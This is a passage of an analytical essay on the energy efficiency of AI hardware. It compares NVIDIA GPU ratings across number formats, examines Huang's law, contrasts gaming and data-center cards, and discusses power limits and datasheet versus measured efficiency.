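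The faster a fleet grows, the closer its efficiency is to that of the newest chips. If its power capacity doubles every year, half of that capacity is always new, and the fleet has 78% of the efficiency of the newest chips, assuming that they improve by 40% a year and nobody retires old ones. If capacity then starts to grow by only 20% a year, the fleet's efficiency rises by just 13% in the first year, because new chips make up a smaller share of the fleet. The mix can also shift quickly toward newer chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that TPU shipments by Broadcom, which supplies many of Google's chips, grew by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

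These effects are weaker in the 34% estimate than they would be for all installed hardware, because Pilz and colleagues counted each leading system once, when it started up. NVIDIA hardware supplied 86% of the performance in their dataset. They estimate that the dataset covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs, so their trend is weak evidence of whether Google's data centers improved at the same pace.

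The gap between 34% for the supercomputers and 40% for leading chips may not need an explanation, since 40% lies within the supercomputers' interval. The larger gap between 34% and the 55% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's top GPUs since 2007 has more to do with the starting year. The supercomputer trend starts in 2019, when the typical large AI system already ran on NVIDIA's V100, which has tensor cores, so the trend excludes their introduction.

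## Energy efficiency from 64-bit to 4-bit number formats

Switching to a shorter number format can raise rated efficiency much more than switching to a newer chip. The table below gives dense ratings for three NVIDIA data-center GPUs, in billions of operations per joule. The B200 and B300 are both from the Blackwell generation.

| Format | H100 (700 W) | B200 (1,000 W) | B300 (1,100 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
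| FP64, ordinary cores | 49 | 37 | 1.1 |
| FP64, tensor cores | 96 | 37 | 1.1 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 96 | 75 | 68 |
| TF32 | 710 | 1,130 | 1,020 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 1,410 | 2,250 | 2,050 |
| INT8 | 2,830 | 4,500 | about 170 |
| FP8 | 2,830 | 4,500 | 4,090 |
| FP6 | none | 4,500 | 4,090 |
| FP4 | none | 9,000 | 12,300 |

The H100's performance and power figures come from NVIDIA's product page. The performance figures for the B200 and B300 are NVIDIA's ratings for eight-GPU servers, divided by eight. The B200's limit of 1,000 watts per GPU comes from NVIDIA's carbon-footprint summary for the B200 server, while the 1,100 watts for the B300 is an estimate by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The table uses half of NVIDIA's sparse rating for every tensor format except the B300's 4-bit format, for which NVIDIA gives a separate dense figure.

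The B200's rated energy efficiency is more than 240 times as high at 4 bits as at 64 bits, and the B300's is more than 10,000 times as high. But using fewer bits doesn't always raise the rated efficiency. FP6 runs no faster than FP8 on either Blackwell chip, so it saves memory but doesn't lower the rated energy per operation. The B300 also performs 24 times as many FP8 operations per joule as INT8 operations, although both formats have 8 bits.

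Errors are common in this kind of data, even in official documents. NVIDIA's carbon-footprint summary lists the B200 server's 32-bit performance as 600 PFLOP/s instead of 600 TFLOP/s, which would overstate the chip's efficiency a thousandfold. The comparison table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives a dense 16-bit rating for the B200 (2.25 PFLOP/s) but a sparse one for the B300 (5 PFLOP/s). At the table's power ratings of 1,200 and 1,400 watts, this makes efficiency appear to rise by 90%. Lockwood's notes on the B200 and B300 give both chips a dense rating of 2.5 PFLOP/s at those power levels, so efficiency actually falls by 14%.

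### Why fewer bits need less energy

A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results. A multiplier for n-digit numbers therefore needs about n² small circuits. In a floating-point format, the chip multiplies only the significant digits this way and adds the exponents. The significant digits include a leading 1 that the chip doesn't need to store.

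| Format | Significant binary digits | Digit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8, with four exponent bits | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

By this count, a 4-bit multiplier is about a thirtieth the size of a 16-bit one. The B200's 4-bit rating is only four times its 16-bit rating, so something other than the multiplier must limit the gain. This is partly because the running total needs more digits than the numbers added to it. NVIDIA's first tensor cores multiplied 16-bit numbers but could add the products in 32 bits, according to NVIDIA's article on the B300. A 32-bit adder doesn't shrink when the inputs do.

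The other part is moving data. A path that carries a fixed number of bits per clock tick can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so halving the number of bits gives a twofold gain here, not a fourfold one. The ratings fit this pattern well. BF16 needs a multiplier about half the size of FP16's, yet the two have the same rating because both have 16 bits. TF32 and FP16 need multipliers of the same size, but FP16 runs twice as fast, probably because TF32 numbers take up 32 bits of storage though they use only 19.

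At the 5,000 femtojoules per bit that Ho's group estimated, fetching one 16-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 80,000 femtojoules, over 500 times as much as the operation itself. A 4-bit number would take 20,000. The actual saving is a little smaller because 4-bit formats need some extra data. An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the data:

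4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per number

This is why NVIDIA says NVFP4 takes up to about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, rather than 4 times less. A model that uses most of its energy for memory traffic can therefore benefit from a shorter format even if the chip's arithmetic rating stays the same.

### What tensor cores add

Tensor cores save energy mainly by using each number several times after reading it. An ordinary core reads three numbers for each multiply-add, the two it multiplies and the running total, so it makes 192 reads for the 64 multiply-adds in a product of two four-by-four matrices. A tensor core does the same work by reading only 48 numbers, which make up the two matrices and the one it adds to their product. It also needs only one instruction for the whole block, so the chip spends less energy fetching and scheduling instructions.

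The advantage grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but only 3n² reads, so the work per number read is

n³ ÷ 3n² = n ÷ 3

This comes to 1.3 multiply-adds per read for four-by-four matrices and 5.3 for sixteen-by-sixteen matrices, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary core. Later generations of tensor cores handle larger matrices, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's A100 also compresses data in hardware and omits some of the buffers that earlier chips used in matrix multiplication.

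On the H100, going from 32 to 16 bits on the ordinary cores doubles the rated throughput, from 66.9 to 133.8 TFLOP/s. Moving the 16-bit work to the tensor cores then multiplies it by 7.4, to 989.4 TFLOP/s. Most of the gain that people attribute to lower precision therefore comes from specialized circuits, and it is available only for matrix multiplication.

### Speed-ups over 32-bit arithmetic

Epoch AI's 2023 survey compared each chip's performance in shorter formats with the same chip's FP32 performance. The last column shows how long ordinary progress would take to match the average speed-up, assuming that 32-bit efficiency doubles every 3.0 years, as the survey found.

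| Format, on tensor cores | Average speed-up over FP32 | H100 | Equivalent progress in 32-bit efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 5 times | 7 times | 7 years |
| FP16 | 8 times | 15 times | 9 years |
| INT8 | 13 times | 30 times | 11 years |
| INT4 | 18 times | none | 12.5 years |

These are ratios of speed, but on paper they are also ratios of efficiency. A chip has one TDP, whatever format it uses, so the power cancels:

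(FP16 rating ÷ TDP) ÷ (FP32 rating ÷ TDP) = FP16 rating ÷ FP32 rating

In use, a chip may draw more power in one format than in another, and then the two ratios differ.

The averages are rough. Epoch AI had only seven chips with a TF32 rating, eight with a 16-bit tensor rating and ten with an INT8 rating. It left out chips without dedicated support for a format, so each average covers a different group of chips. This is probably why INT8 seems only 1.6 times as fast as FP16, when it is twice as fast on the H100.

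Since then, the gap between formats has widened. The B200 is 15 times as fast in TF32 as in FP32, 30 times as fast in FP16, 60 times in FP8 and 120 times in FP4. The TF32 and FP16 ratios are about double the H100's, which means the shorter formats are improving faster than FP32. The trend in one format is therefore no longer much use for estimating the others.

### 64-bit efficiency falls while 4-bit efficiency rises

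NVIDIA's B300 came out about three years after the H100 and is much more energy-efficient in some number formats but much less efficient in others.

| Ratings compared | Change in operations per joule | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, tensor cores | −99% | −77% |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | −29% | −11% |
| TF32, 16-bit or FP8 | +45% | +13% |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on the B300 | +334% | +63% |

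Extending the FP32 efficiency series from the 2019 and 2023 surveys with only NVIDIA's top data-center chips would now show a decline.

In the study of 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs, energy efficiency rose only about half as fast for 64-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. 64-bit efficiency peaked with the H100, whose 64-bit tensor cores were twice as fast as its ordinary cores. NVIDIA gives the B200 a single 64-bit rating for both kinds of core, which is only slightly above the rating for the H100's ordinary cores, and the B200 uses more power. The B300 then lost nearly all of the remaining 64-bit efficiency.

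NVIDIA had good reason to give up this hardware, since a 64-bit multiplier needs about 700 times as many digit products as a 4-bit one and neural networks have little use for the extra digits. Scientific simulations often need them, so for some buyers the B300 is much worse than its predecessor. Software can make up for some of the loss by combining several short multiplications into a long one. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA lists 33 TFLOP/s for native 64-bit arithmetic and 200 TFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication emulated on tensor cores.

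The B300's 4-bit rating is three times its 8-bit rating, though halving the number of bits usually only doubles performance. The extra gain appears only in dense ratings. The B200 and B300 have the same sparse 4-bit rating, 144 PFLOP/s per eight-GPU server, so 4-bit efficiency based on sparse ratings fell by 9% from the B200 to the B300. Based on dense ratings, it rose by 36%.

Chipmakers often compare generations using different number formats. NVIDIA describes the 15 PFLOP/s of the most powerful B300 version as a 7.5-fold improvement on the H100. That figure compares dense 4-bit performance on the B300 with dense 8-bit performance on the H100, and does not account for the increase in power from 700 to 1,400 watts. The improvement per watt is 3.75-fold, or 1.25-fold when both chips use 8-bit formats.

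### Huang's law

The best-known comparison of this kind is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It holds that the AI performance of a single GPU rose a thousandfold in eight years. Wright (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell architecture for AI factory*, shows NVIDIA's slide for it, which runs from 19 TFLOP/s for the Pascal generation in 2016 to 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell in 2024. The Pascal figure is a 16-bit rating of the P100, and the Blackwell figure is a sparse 4-bit rating of the B200. After the first step, each new generation on the slide also has a more favorable kind of rating:

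| Step | Gain on the slide | Change in the ratings | Gain at dense 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal to Volta | 6.8 times | None, but Volta added tensor cores | 6.8 times |
| Volta to Ampere | 4.8 times | Sparse instead of dense | 2.4 times |
| Ampere to Hopper | 6.5 times | 8 bits instead of 16 | 3.2 times |
| Hopper to Blackwell | 5.0 times | 4 bits instead of 8 | 2.5 times |

Calculating efficiency from the law requires matching each performance rating with the power of the chip version that reaches it. NVIDIA sold the P100 as a 250-watt card and a 300-watt module, and the 19 TFLOP/s rating matches the card. According to Lockwood, the 20,000 TFLOP/s rating is for the B200 at 1,200 watts, not 1,000. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* (2024) names the B100 as the Blackwell chip in Huang's comparison, but that 700-watt chip would reach only about 14,000 TFLOP/s.

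| P100 to B200 | Gain in eight years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, 16-bit to sparse 4-bit | 1,050 times | 139% | 0.8 years |
| Performance per watt, same ratings | 220 times | 96% | 1.0 years |
| Performance per watt, 16-bit to dense 4-bit | 110 times | 80% | 1.2 years |
| Performance per watt, dense 16-bit for both | 27 times | 51% | 1.7 years |

With the other version of either chip, the last doubling time is still between 1.6 and 1.7 years. Higher power accounts for a factor of 4.8 in the thousandfold gain, the change from 16 to 4 bits for a factor of 4, and sparsity for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 27 is the improvement in 16-bit operations per joule.

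Even this gain includes the arrival of tensor cores with Volta. The V100, the main Volta chip, had about the same power rating as the P100, so the step between those two chips alone accounts for nearly a sevenfold gain in efficiency. That leaves a factor of only about four for the six years the slide shows between Volta and Blackwell, or 26% a year. The law's doubling every ten months or so therefore includes a 16-bit hardware trend that, after Volta, doubles about every three years.

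Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law for covering only a few recent generations and for mixing number formats even though shorter ones can do less. They also think it implausible that formats could keep getting shorter at this pace. Huang's law implies a growth rate about twice the 68.7% a year that they found for 16-bit performance.

NVIDIA's presentation also claims a much larger improvement in the energy needed to generate one token (a word or part of a word) with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. It gives 17,000 joules on Pascal and 0.4 on Blackwell, and rounds the improvement to 45,000 times. The datasheets account for a factor of 220 at most, so a further factor of nearly 200 must have come from memory, networking and software. The comparison is therefore much more useful for judging how efficiently chips run very large models than for measuring FLOP per joule. It is also unusually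 unfavorable to the older chip. At 16 bits, such a model takes up 3.6 terabytes, and a P100 had 16 gigabytes of memory, so about 225 of them would have been needed to hold it.

### Whether fewer bits count as progress

If a model trains and runs as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, its owner gets the same result for less energy, even though each operation is less precise. On this view, a trend measured in a fixed format leaves out a real improvement. The evidence that 8-bit numbers can match 16-bit ones is now strong. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. In smaller test runs, the training loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

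Results at 4 bits are more recent. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used the 4-bit format NVFP4 to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. Its loss at the end of training was a little over 1.5% higher than with FP8. NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 to pretrain a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026. NVIDIA also says that when finished models are run in NVFP4, their accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8. All the 4-bit evidence here comes from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, but the models are large enough to take the results seriously.

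The gain in a real training run is smaller than the ratings suggest, because some of the work stays in longer formats. In the 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept roughly 15% of the main layers at 16 bits. If 15% of all operations on a B200 run at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits, the average is

1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 9.0 + 0.15 ÷ 2.25) ≈ 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

That is 2.8 times the 16-bit rating, not 4 times, because the layers that stay at 16 bits use about 40% of the energy while performing 15% of the operations.

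The argument against counting shorter formats as progress applies more to forecasts than to past gains. Going from 16 to 4 bits multiplied the rated efficiency by four, or 19% a year over the eight years of Huang's law, but only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. FP4 can represent just 15 values, a 2-bit format could represent at most four, and a 1-bit format two. The shared scale factors would also make up more of the data. With one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, a 2-bit format would need 2.5 bits per number, so it would cut memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 compared with NVFP4.

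As with the jump from tensor cores, a history of AI's energy use should include the efficiency gain from smaller number formats to the extent that laboratories switched to them, while a forecast should treat that gain separately. A laboratory that still trains at 16 bits gains nothing from a chip's higher 4-bit rating.

### Bit-operations as a compromise

Some analysts put all the formats on one scale by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits. A trillion 16-bit operations and four trillion 4-bit operations both count as 16 trillion bit-operations. US export controls on AI chips use essentially the same measure, called "total processing performance".

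The B200 performs 36 trillion bit-operations per joule whether it runs at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The measure still reflects some of designers' work on short formats. From the H100 to the B300, the best score on each chip rises from 22.6 to 49.1 trillion bit-operations per joule, or about 29% a year. That is between the 13% a year at a fixed format and the 63% a year for the best available format.

The weakness is that nothing makes an operation's value proportional to its number of bits. If a model trains equally well at 4 bits, a 4-bit operation is worth as much as a 16-bit one, and bit-operations give it only a quarter of the credit. If training fails at 4 bits, the operation is worth nothing for that purpose. Nor does the measure reflect the work inside the multiplier, which grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. The choice of weight has a large effect on the trend, as the dense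 version of Huang's comparison shows:

| Weight given to each operation | Gain per watt, P100 to B200 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all formats | 110 times | 1.2 years |
| Proportional to bits | 27 times | 1.7 years |
| Proportional to bits squared | 7 times | 2.9 years |

The middle row equals the result for dense 16-bit ratings because the B200's performance exactly doubles each time the number of bits halves. Bit-operations add information to the 16-bit rating only for chips that break this pattern, like the B300 at 4 bits.

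Even the number of bits in a format can be ambiguous. The B200 performs 21 trillion bit-operations per joule in TF32 if the format counts as 19 bits and 36 trillion if it counts as 32. Measuring bit-operations per joule also doesn't remove the jump from tensor cores. The H100 performs 3.1 trillion with 32-bit numbers on its ordinary cores and 22.6 trillion with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores, so a series that switches from the first to the second still rises by a factor of seven.

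## Consumer and data-center chips compared

Whether a consumer or data-center GPU looks more efficient also depends on the number format. The table pairs leading cards from GeForce, NVIDIA's consumer line, with the company's main data-center GPUs from about the same time. Values are in billions of operations per joule, calculated from peak dense ratings and rated power.

| GeForce card and data-center GPU | FP32, GeForce | FP32, data center | Tensor FP16, GeForce | Tensor FP16, data center |
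|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti and P100 | 45 | 35 | none | none |
| RTX 2080 Ti and V100 | 55 | 52 | 219 | 417 |
| RTX 3090 and A100 | 102 | 49 | 203 | 780 |
| RTX 4090 and H100 | 184 | 96 | 367 | 1,410 |
| RTX 5090 and B200 | 182 | 75 | 364 | 2,250 |

The data-center values are for server modules rated at 300 watts (P100 and V100), 400 (A100), 700 (H100) and 1,000 (B200). The V100's generation had no GeForce cards, so the table pairs it with the RTX 2080 Ti, which came out a year later.

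In FP32, the GeForce card is more efficient in every pair, even though machine learning chips were more efficient than general GPUs on average in Epoch AI's 2023 survey. The RTX 4090 and the H100 have almost the same number of FP32 cores, 16,384 and 16,896, and TSMC makes both with its 4N process. The RTX 4090 runs its cores 27% faster and has a power rating 250 watts lower. But the H100's 700 watts must also cover its tensor cores at full load, very fast memory and links to other chips. The H100 would probably draw less power when running a program that uses only the FP32 cores, so its figure of 96 billion FLOP per joule is likely an underestimate.

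In tensor FP16, the H100 is nearly four times as energy-efficient as the RTX 4090. A factor of two in that difference comes from a restriction on GeForce cards, which halves their speed when tensor cores keep the running total of their products in 32 bits instead of 16. Training normally needs 32 bits because a 16-bit total loses small additions. For example, adding 1 to an FP16 total of 2,048 leaves it at 2,048. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 330 TFLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 165 with 32-bit ones. If it ran at 330 TFLOP/s with 32-bit totals, it would perform 734 billion FLOP per joule, and the H100 would be 1.9 times as efficient.

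The restriction is easy to miss in the published ratings. NVIDIA's 2022 white paper lists the RTX 4090's 8-bit performance with 32-bit accumulation as 661 TFLOP/s, but NVIDIA's white paper on the RTX 5090 lists the 4090's as 330 TFLOP/s.

Neither the GTX 1080 Ti nor the P100 had tensor cores, but their 16-bit performance differed. The P100 was twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32, while the GTX 1080 Ti was far slower in FP16. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) found in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* that switching to mixed 16-bit precision made training about half as fast on the cards they tested from that generation and the one before.

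### One chip design, several cards

NVIDIA often uses the same chip design in gaming, workstation and data-center cards. The next table compares cards built on two such designs, AD102 (used in the RTX 4090) and GB202 (used in the RTX 5090). The ratings for the workstation cards come from NVIDIA's white paper on its professional line.

| Card | Design | Boost clock | Power | FP32 | Tensor FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
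| RTX 4090, gaming | AD102 | 2,520 MHz | 450 W | 184 | 367 |
| L40, data center | AD102 | 2,490 MHz | 300 W | 302 | 603 |
| RTX 6000 Ada, workstation | AD102 | 2,505 MHz | 300 W | 304 | 1,210 |
| RTX 5090, gaming | GB202 | 2,407 MHz | 575 W | 182 | 364 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | GB202 | 2,617 MHz | 600 W | 210 | 840 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, workstation | GB202 | 2,280 MHz | 300 W | 366 | 1,460 |

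By its specifications, the Max-Q card is slightly more efficient than the H100 in tensor FP16 and four times as efficient as the RTX 5090. It has somewhat more active cores than the RTX 5090, but nearly all of its efficiency advantage over that card comes from its full tensor rate and lower power limit. GeForce cards are therefore inefficient at 16-bit work mostly because of how NVIDIA configures them.

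The half rate also doesn't neatly separate consumer cards from the rest. NVIDIA doesn't specify how the L40, a data-center card, accumulates its sums, but its 181 TFLOP/s is exactly what the GeForce half rate would give at the L40's clock speed and tensor core count.

In FP32, the L40 is rated 64% more efficient than the RTX 4090, with 10% more performance on a third less power. The two boost clocks are only 1% apart, so a lower rated clock doesn't explain the difference. The L40 probably can't hold its boost clock under a heavy load. NVIDIA (2023) gives it a base clock of 735 MHz, compared with about 2,230 MHz for the RTX 4090. At base clocks, the L40 would perform 89 billion FLOP per joule and the RTX 4090 about 162 billion, which reverses the ranking. At its power limit, each card can probably sustain a clock between its base and boost clocks.

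### Why a slower chip can do more per joule

Most of the power a busy chip uses goes into charging and discharging its circuits. This dynamic power is roughly

dynamic power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The number of operations per second is proportional to the frequency too, so dividing power by performance removes the frequency:

energy per operation ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Slowing the clock saves dynamic energy per operation only if the voltage is also lowered, which is possible because transistors need less voltage to switch more slowly. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, energy per operation grows with the square of the frequency and power with the cube.

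This gives a rough estimate of how fast the L40 could run. Suppose the RTX 4090 uses 450 watts at its boost clock. The L40 has 18,176 cores, and to stay within 300 watts it would have to run at

2,520 MHz × (300 ÷ 450 × 16,384 ÷ 18,176)^(1/3) ≈ 2,130 MHz

Its efficiency would then be about 258 billion FLOP per joule, 40% above the RTX 4090's rather than the rated 64%.

Actual chips deviate from the cube law because some of their power doesn't depend on the clock and because the voltage can fall only so far. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, measured four NVIDIA data-center GPUs at many clock speeds, using molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rose in a straight line up to a certain frequency, f_t, and curved upward beyond it:

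P(f) = P₀ + a₁f + a₂(f − f_t)²

P₀ is the power that doesn't depend on the clock, and a₂ sets how sharply the curve bends. If performance is proportional to f, efficiency is f ÷ P(f). Setting its derivative to zero gives the most efficient clock:

f* = √(f_t² + P₀ ÷ a₂)

Afzal and colleagues give an approximation without the f_t² term. Efficiency falls below f* because the constant power is spread over fewer operations, and above f* because power rises faster than speed. In the stress test, efficiency peaked at around 1,005 MHz, while the top clocks of the four GPUs range from 1,410 to 1,980 MHz. Chips running at their highest clock, including data-center chips, are therefore usually past their most efficient point.

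### What happens when owners limit the power

The hardware review site Igor's Lab made an RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card, run much like an RTX A6000, a 300-watt workstation card with the same chip design. It limited the gaming card to 300 watts and copied the workstation card's voltage and frequency settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3090 Ti Is a Surprisingly Efficient Gaming Beast*. PC Gamer's *An RTX 3090 Ti set to a 300W limit* reports that average power fell from 465.7 to 313.8 watts and the frame rate in games fell from 107.4 to 96.3 per second, so frames per joule rose by 33%. NVIDIA's FP32 ratings for the two cards imply a 45% gap in efficiency. The test reproduced most of that gap, though it measured frames rather than FLOP.

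The RTX 4090 shows the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Improving Nvidia RTX 4090 Efficiency Through Power Limiting* reports that an 80% power limit lowered the card's power by 14% and its performance by 3% in one graphics benchmark, so efficiency rose by 13%. With a 50% limit, the card averaged 224 watts at 1,644 MHz. The cube law predicts only about 125 watts at that clock, so it greatly overstates the savings from large cuts in clock speed.

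For neural networks, the gains vary more. *NVIDIA GPU Power Limit vs Performance*, by dbkinghorn, reports that four RTX A5000 workstation cards kept over 95% of their performance at 190 watts each instead of the usual 230. But López-Rauhut and colleagues gained only 4% to 5% by limiting an RTX A6000 and an RTX 5000 Ada while training an image classifier. NVIDIA already keeps both of these workstation cards to modest power, which may explain the small gain. The group also measured the power of the whole server, whose other parts dilute any saving in the GPU. Older cards gained more, and the group cites a study that improved the efficiency of an H100 module by up to 45% on similar work.

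A power limit can also be too low. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested language models on GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. With a single request at a time, a 400-watt limit did not slow the model, because memory was the bottleneck. At 300 watts, the model ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. When four requests arrived each second, the model used 4% less energy per token at 300 watts than at 400.

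### GeForce flagships since 2010

The FP32 energy efficiency of GeForce cards has improved slowly and, until recently, fairly steadily. The values below use the boost clock where a card has one. They exclude the Titan cards and later upgrades such as the RTX 3090 Ti.

| Card | Release | FP32, TFLOP/s | Power | Billion FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | Nov. 2010 | 1.58 | 244 W | 6.5 |
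| GTX 680 | March 2012 | 3.25 | 195 W | 17 |
| GTX 780 Ti | Nov. 2013 | 5.3 | 250 W | 21 |
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | 6.1 | 250 W | 24 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11.3 | 250 W | 45 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Sept. 2018 | 14.2 | 260 W | 55 |
| RTX 3090 | Sept. 2020 | 35.6 | 350 W | 102 |
| RTX 4090 | Oct. 2022 | 82.6 | 450 W | 184 |
| RTX 5090 | Jan. 2025 | 104.8 | 575 W | 182 |

From the first card to the last, efficiency rose 28-fold in 14.2 years:

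14.2 years × ln 2 ÷ ln 28.1 ≈ 3.0 years

A least-squares line through all nine cards also gives a doubling time of 3.0 years (90% confidence interval: 2.6 to 3.5 years), or an improvement of 26% a year. This matches the 3.0 years that Epoch AI found for machine learning chips in the same format. Without the RTX 5090, the doubling time would be 2.8 years.

Part of the gain from the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 3090 comes from a change in how NVIDIA arranged the cores. Each block of cores in the newer generation could do twice as many FP32 operations per clock cycle, but half of those cores also had to handle integer arithmetic. Rated FP32 performance rose by a factor of 2.5 between the two cards, while NVIDIA claims that the newer generation is at most 1.7 times as fast in traditional graphics.

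In tensor FP16 with 32-bit accumulation, GeForce efficiency rose only from 219 to 364 billion FLOP per joule between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5090, or 8% a year, which means doubling every 8.6 years. Over a similar period, from the V100 to the B200, data-center efficiency in this format rose more than fivefold. Using this newer format therefore makes progress look faster in data-center chips but much slower in gaming cards, when all the gaming cards compared have tensor cores.

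FP32 efficiency rose by only 20% from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 2080 Ti, which has tensor cores. But López-Rauhut and colleagues trained their image classifier about five times as efficiently on cards from the newer generation as on cards from the older one, partly because of the tensor cores and partly because the newer cards could use better software.

### No gain from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090

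The RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the RTX 4090 in FP32 and uses 28% more power, so its efficiency is 1% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that NVIDIA used a larger die on the same manufacturing process. The previous generation had moved from a Samsung 8-nanometer process to TSMC's 4N and gained much more. Cheaper models show a similar break:

| Models | Change in FP32 per watt, 30 to 40 series | Change, 40 to 50 series |
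|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, 4090, 5090 | +80% | −1% |
| RTX 3080, 4080, 5080 | +64% | +3% |
| RTX 3070 Ti, 4070 Ti, 5070 Ti | +88% | +4% |
| RTX 3070, 4070, 5070 | +58% | −15% |

(For the RTX 3080, the table uses 29.8 TFLOP/s, which follows from its core count and clock. NVIDIA's white paper on the RTX 5090 lists 34.1, apparently copied from the RTX 3080 Ti. With that figure, the gain would be 43%.)

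Shorter formats don't change the result much. The RTX 5090 introduced FP4, which is more useful for neural networks than 4-bit whole numbers because it covers a wider range of values. But the RTX 5090's rating of 2.9 trillion FP4 operations per joule is almost exactly the same as the RTX 4090's rating for 4-bit whole numbers.

The design itself did improve a little. At 300 watts, the RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q is rated 20% more efficient in FP32 than the RTX 6000 Ada, because it has a third more cores and runs them 9% slower. By the cube law, an RTX 5090 limited to 450 watts would be about 17% more efficient than the RTX 4090, but NVIDIA gave up that gain for more speed. A 20% gain in more than two years is still well below the long-run pace of 26% a year.

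### What each market rewards

People who buy gaming cards mostly compare frame rates and prices. A card in a home computer may run for only a few hours a day, so an extra 100 watts adds little to its owner's electricity bill, and the main limits on power are heat and noise. A maker can therefore raise the clock speed well past the most efficient point to win a benchmark. The RTX 3090 Ti was only about 5% to 10% faster than the RTX 3090, according to Tom's Hardware, and used 100 watts more.

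Data-center operators run their chips around the clock and have to power and cool thousands of them. The L40 has no fan and depends on the server's airflow, which favors a modest power limit. But operators sometimes accept more energy per operation to gain speed. A chip like the H100 comes with costly memory and networking, and running it faster gets more work out of that equipment, which helps explain its 700-watt rating.

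### What FLOP per watt leaves out

Memory is a large part of what data-center buyers pay for. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 3,352 gigabytes per second, according to Afzal and colleagues, while the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and 1,008 gigabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Holding it requires two H100s, rated at 1,400 watts together, or six RTX 4090s, rated at 2,700 watts. The RTX 5090 did improve on its predecessor in bandwidth per watt, by 39%. That matters for running language models, because memory bandwidth often limits their speed.

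Only some programs need fast links between chips. The H100 has NVIDIA's NVLink connections, which the RTX 4090 and the L40 lack. When López-Rauhut and colleagues trained their image classifier on two RTX A6000s, an NVLink bridge helped only at smaller batch sizes. Their model fits on one card. A model spread over thousands of chips exchanges far more data, so slow links would leave expensive processors idle but still drawing power.

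Reliability matters more as the number of chips grows. The L40 checks its memory for errors by default, and NVIDIA's product brief estimates 1.86 million hours between failures in a well-controlled environment. With 10,000 of these cards, one would still fail about every eight days. A chip's FLOP per watt doesn't include the energy a training run uses to repeat work lost to failures.

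## Datasheet efficiency and measured efficiency

Apart from Google's production figures, the estimates so far divide a maker's peak rating by a power rating. A chip in use seldom matches either one, and its efficiency then depends on how far it misses each:

achieved efficiency = (peak × share of peak reached) ÷ (TDP × share of TDP drawn)

A chip that reaches 60% of its peak while drawing 75% of its TDP achieves 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 80%, of its datasheet efficiency. A steady ratio leaves the datasheet trend intact, while a changing one bends it:

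growth in ln(achieved) = growth in ln(datasheet) + growth in ln(share of peak ÷ share of TDP)

Suppose datasheet efficiency grows by 40% a year for ten years, while the ratio of achieved to datasheet efficiency falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because the newest chips reach only half their peak performance at full power. Datasheet efficiency then rises 29-fold, but achieved efficiency rises only 18-fold, or 34% a year. Achieved efficiency doubles every 2.4 years, compared with every 2.1 years for datasheet efficiency.

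### An early correction for tensor cores

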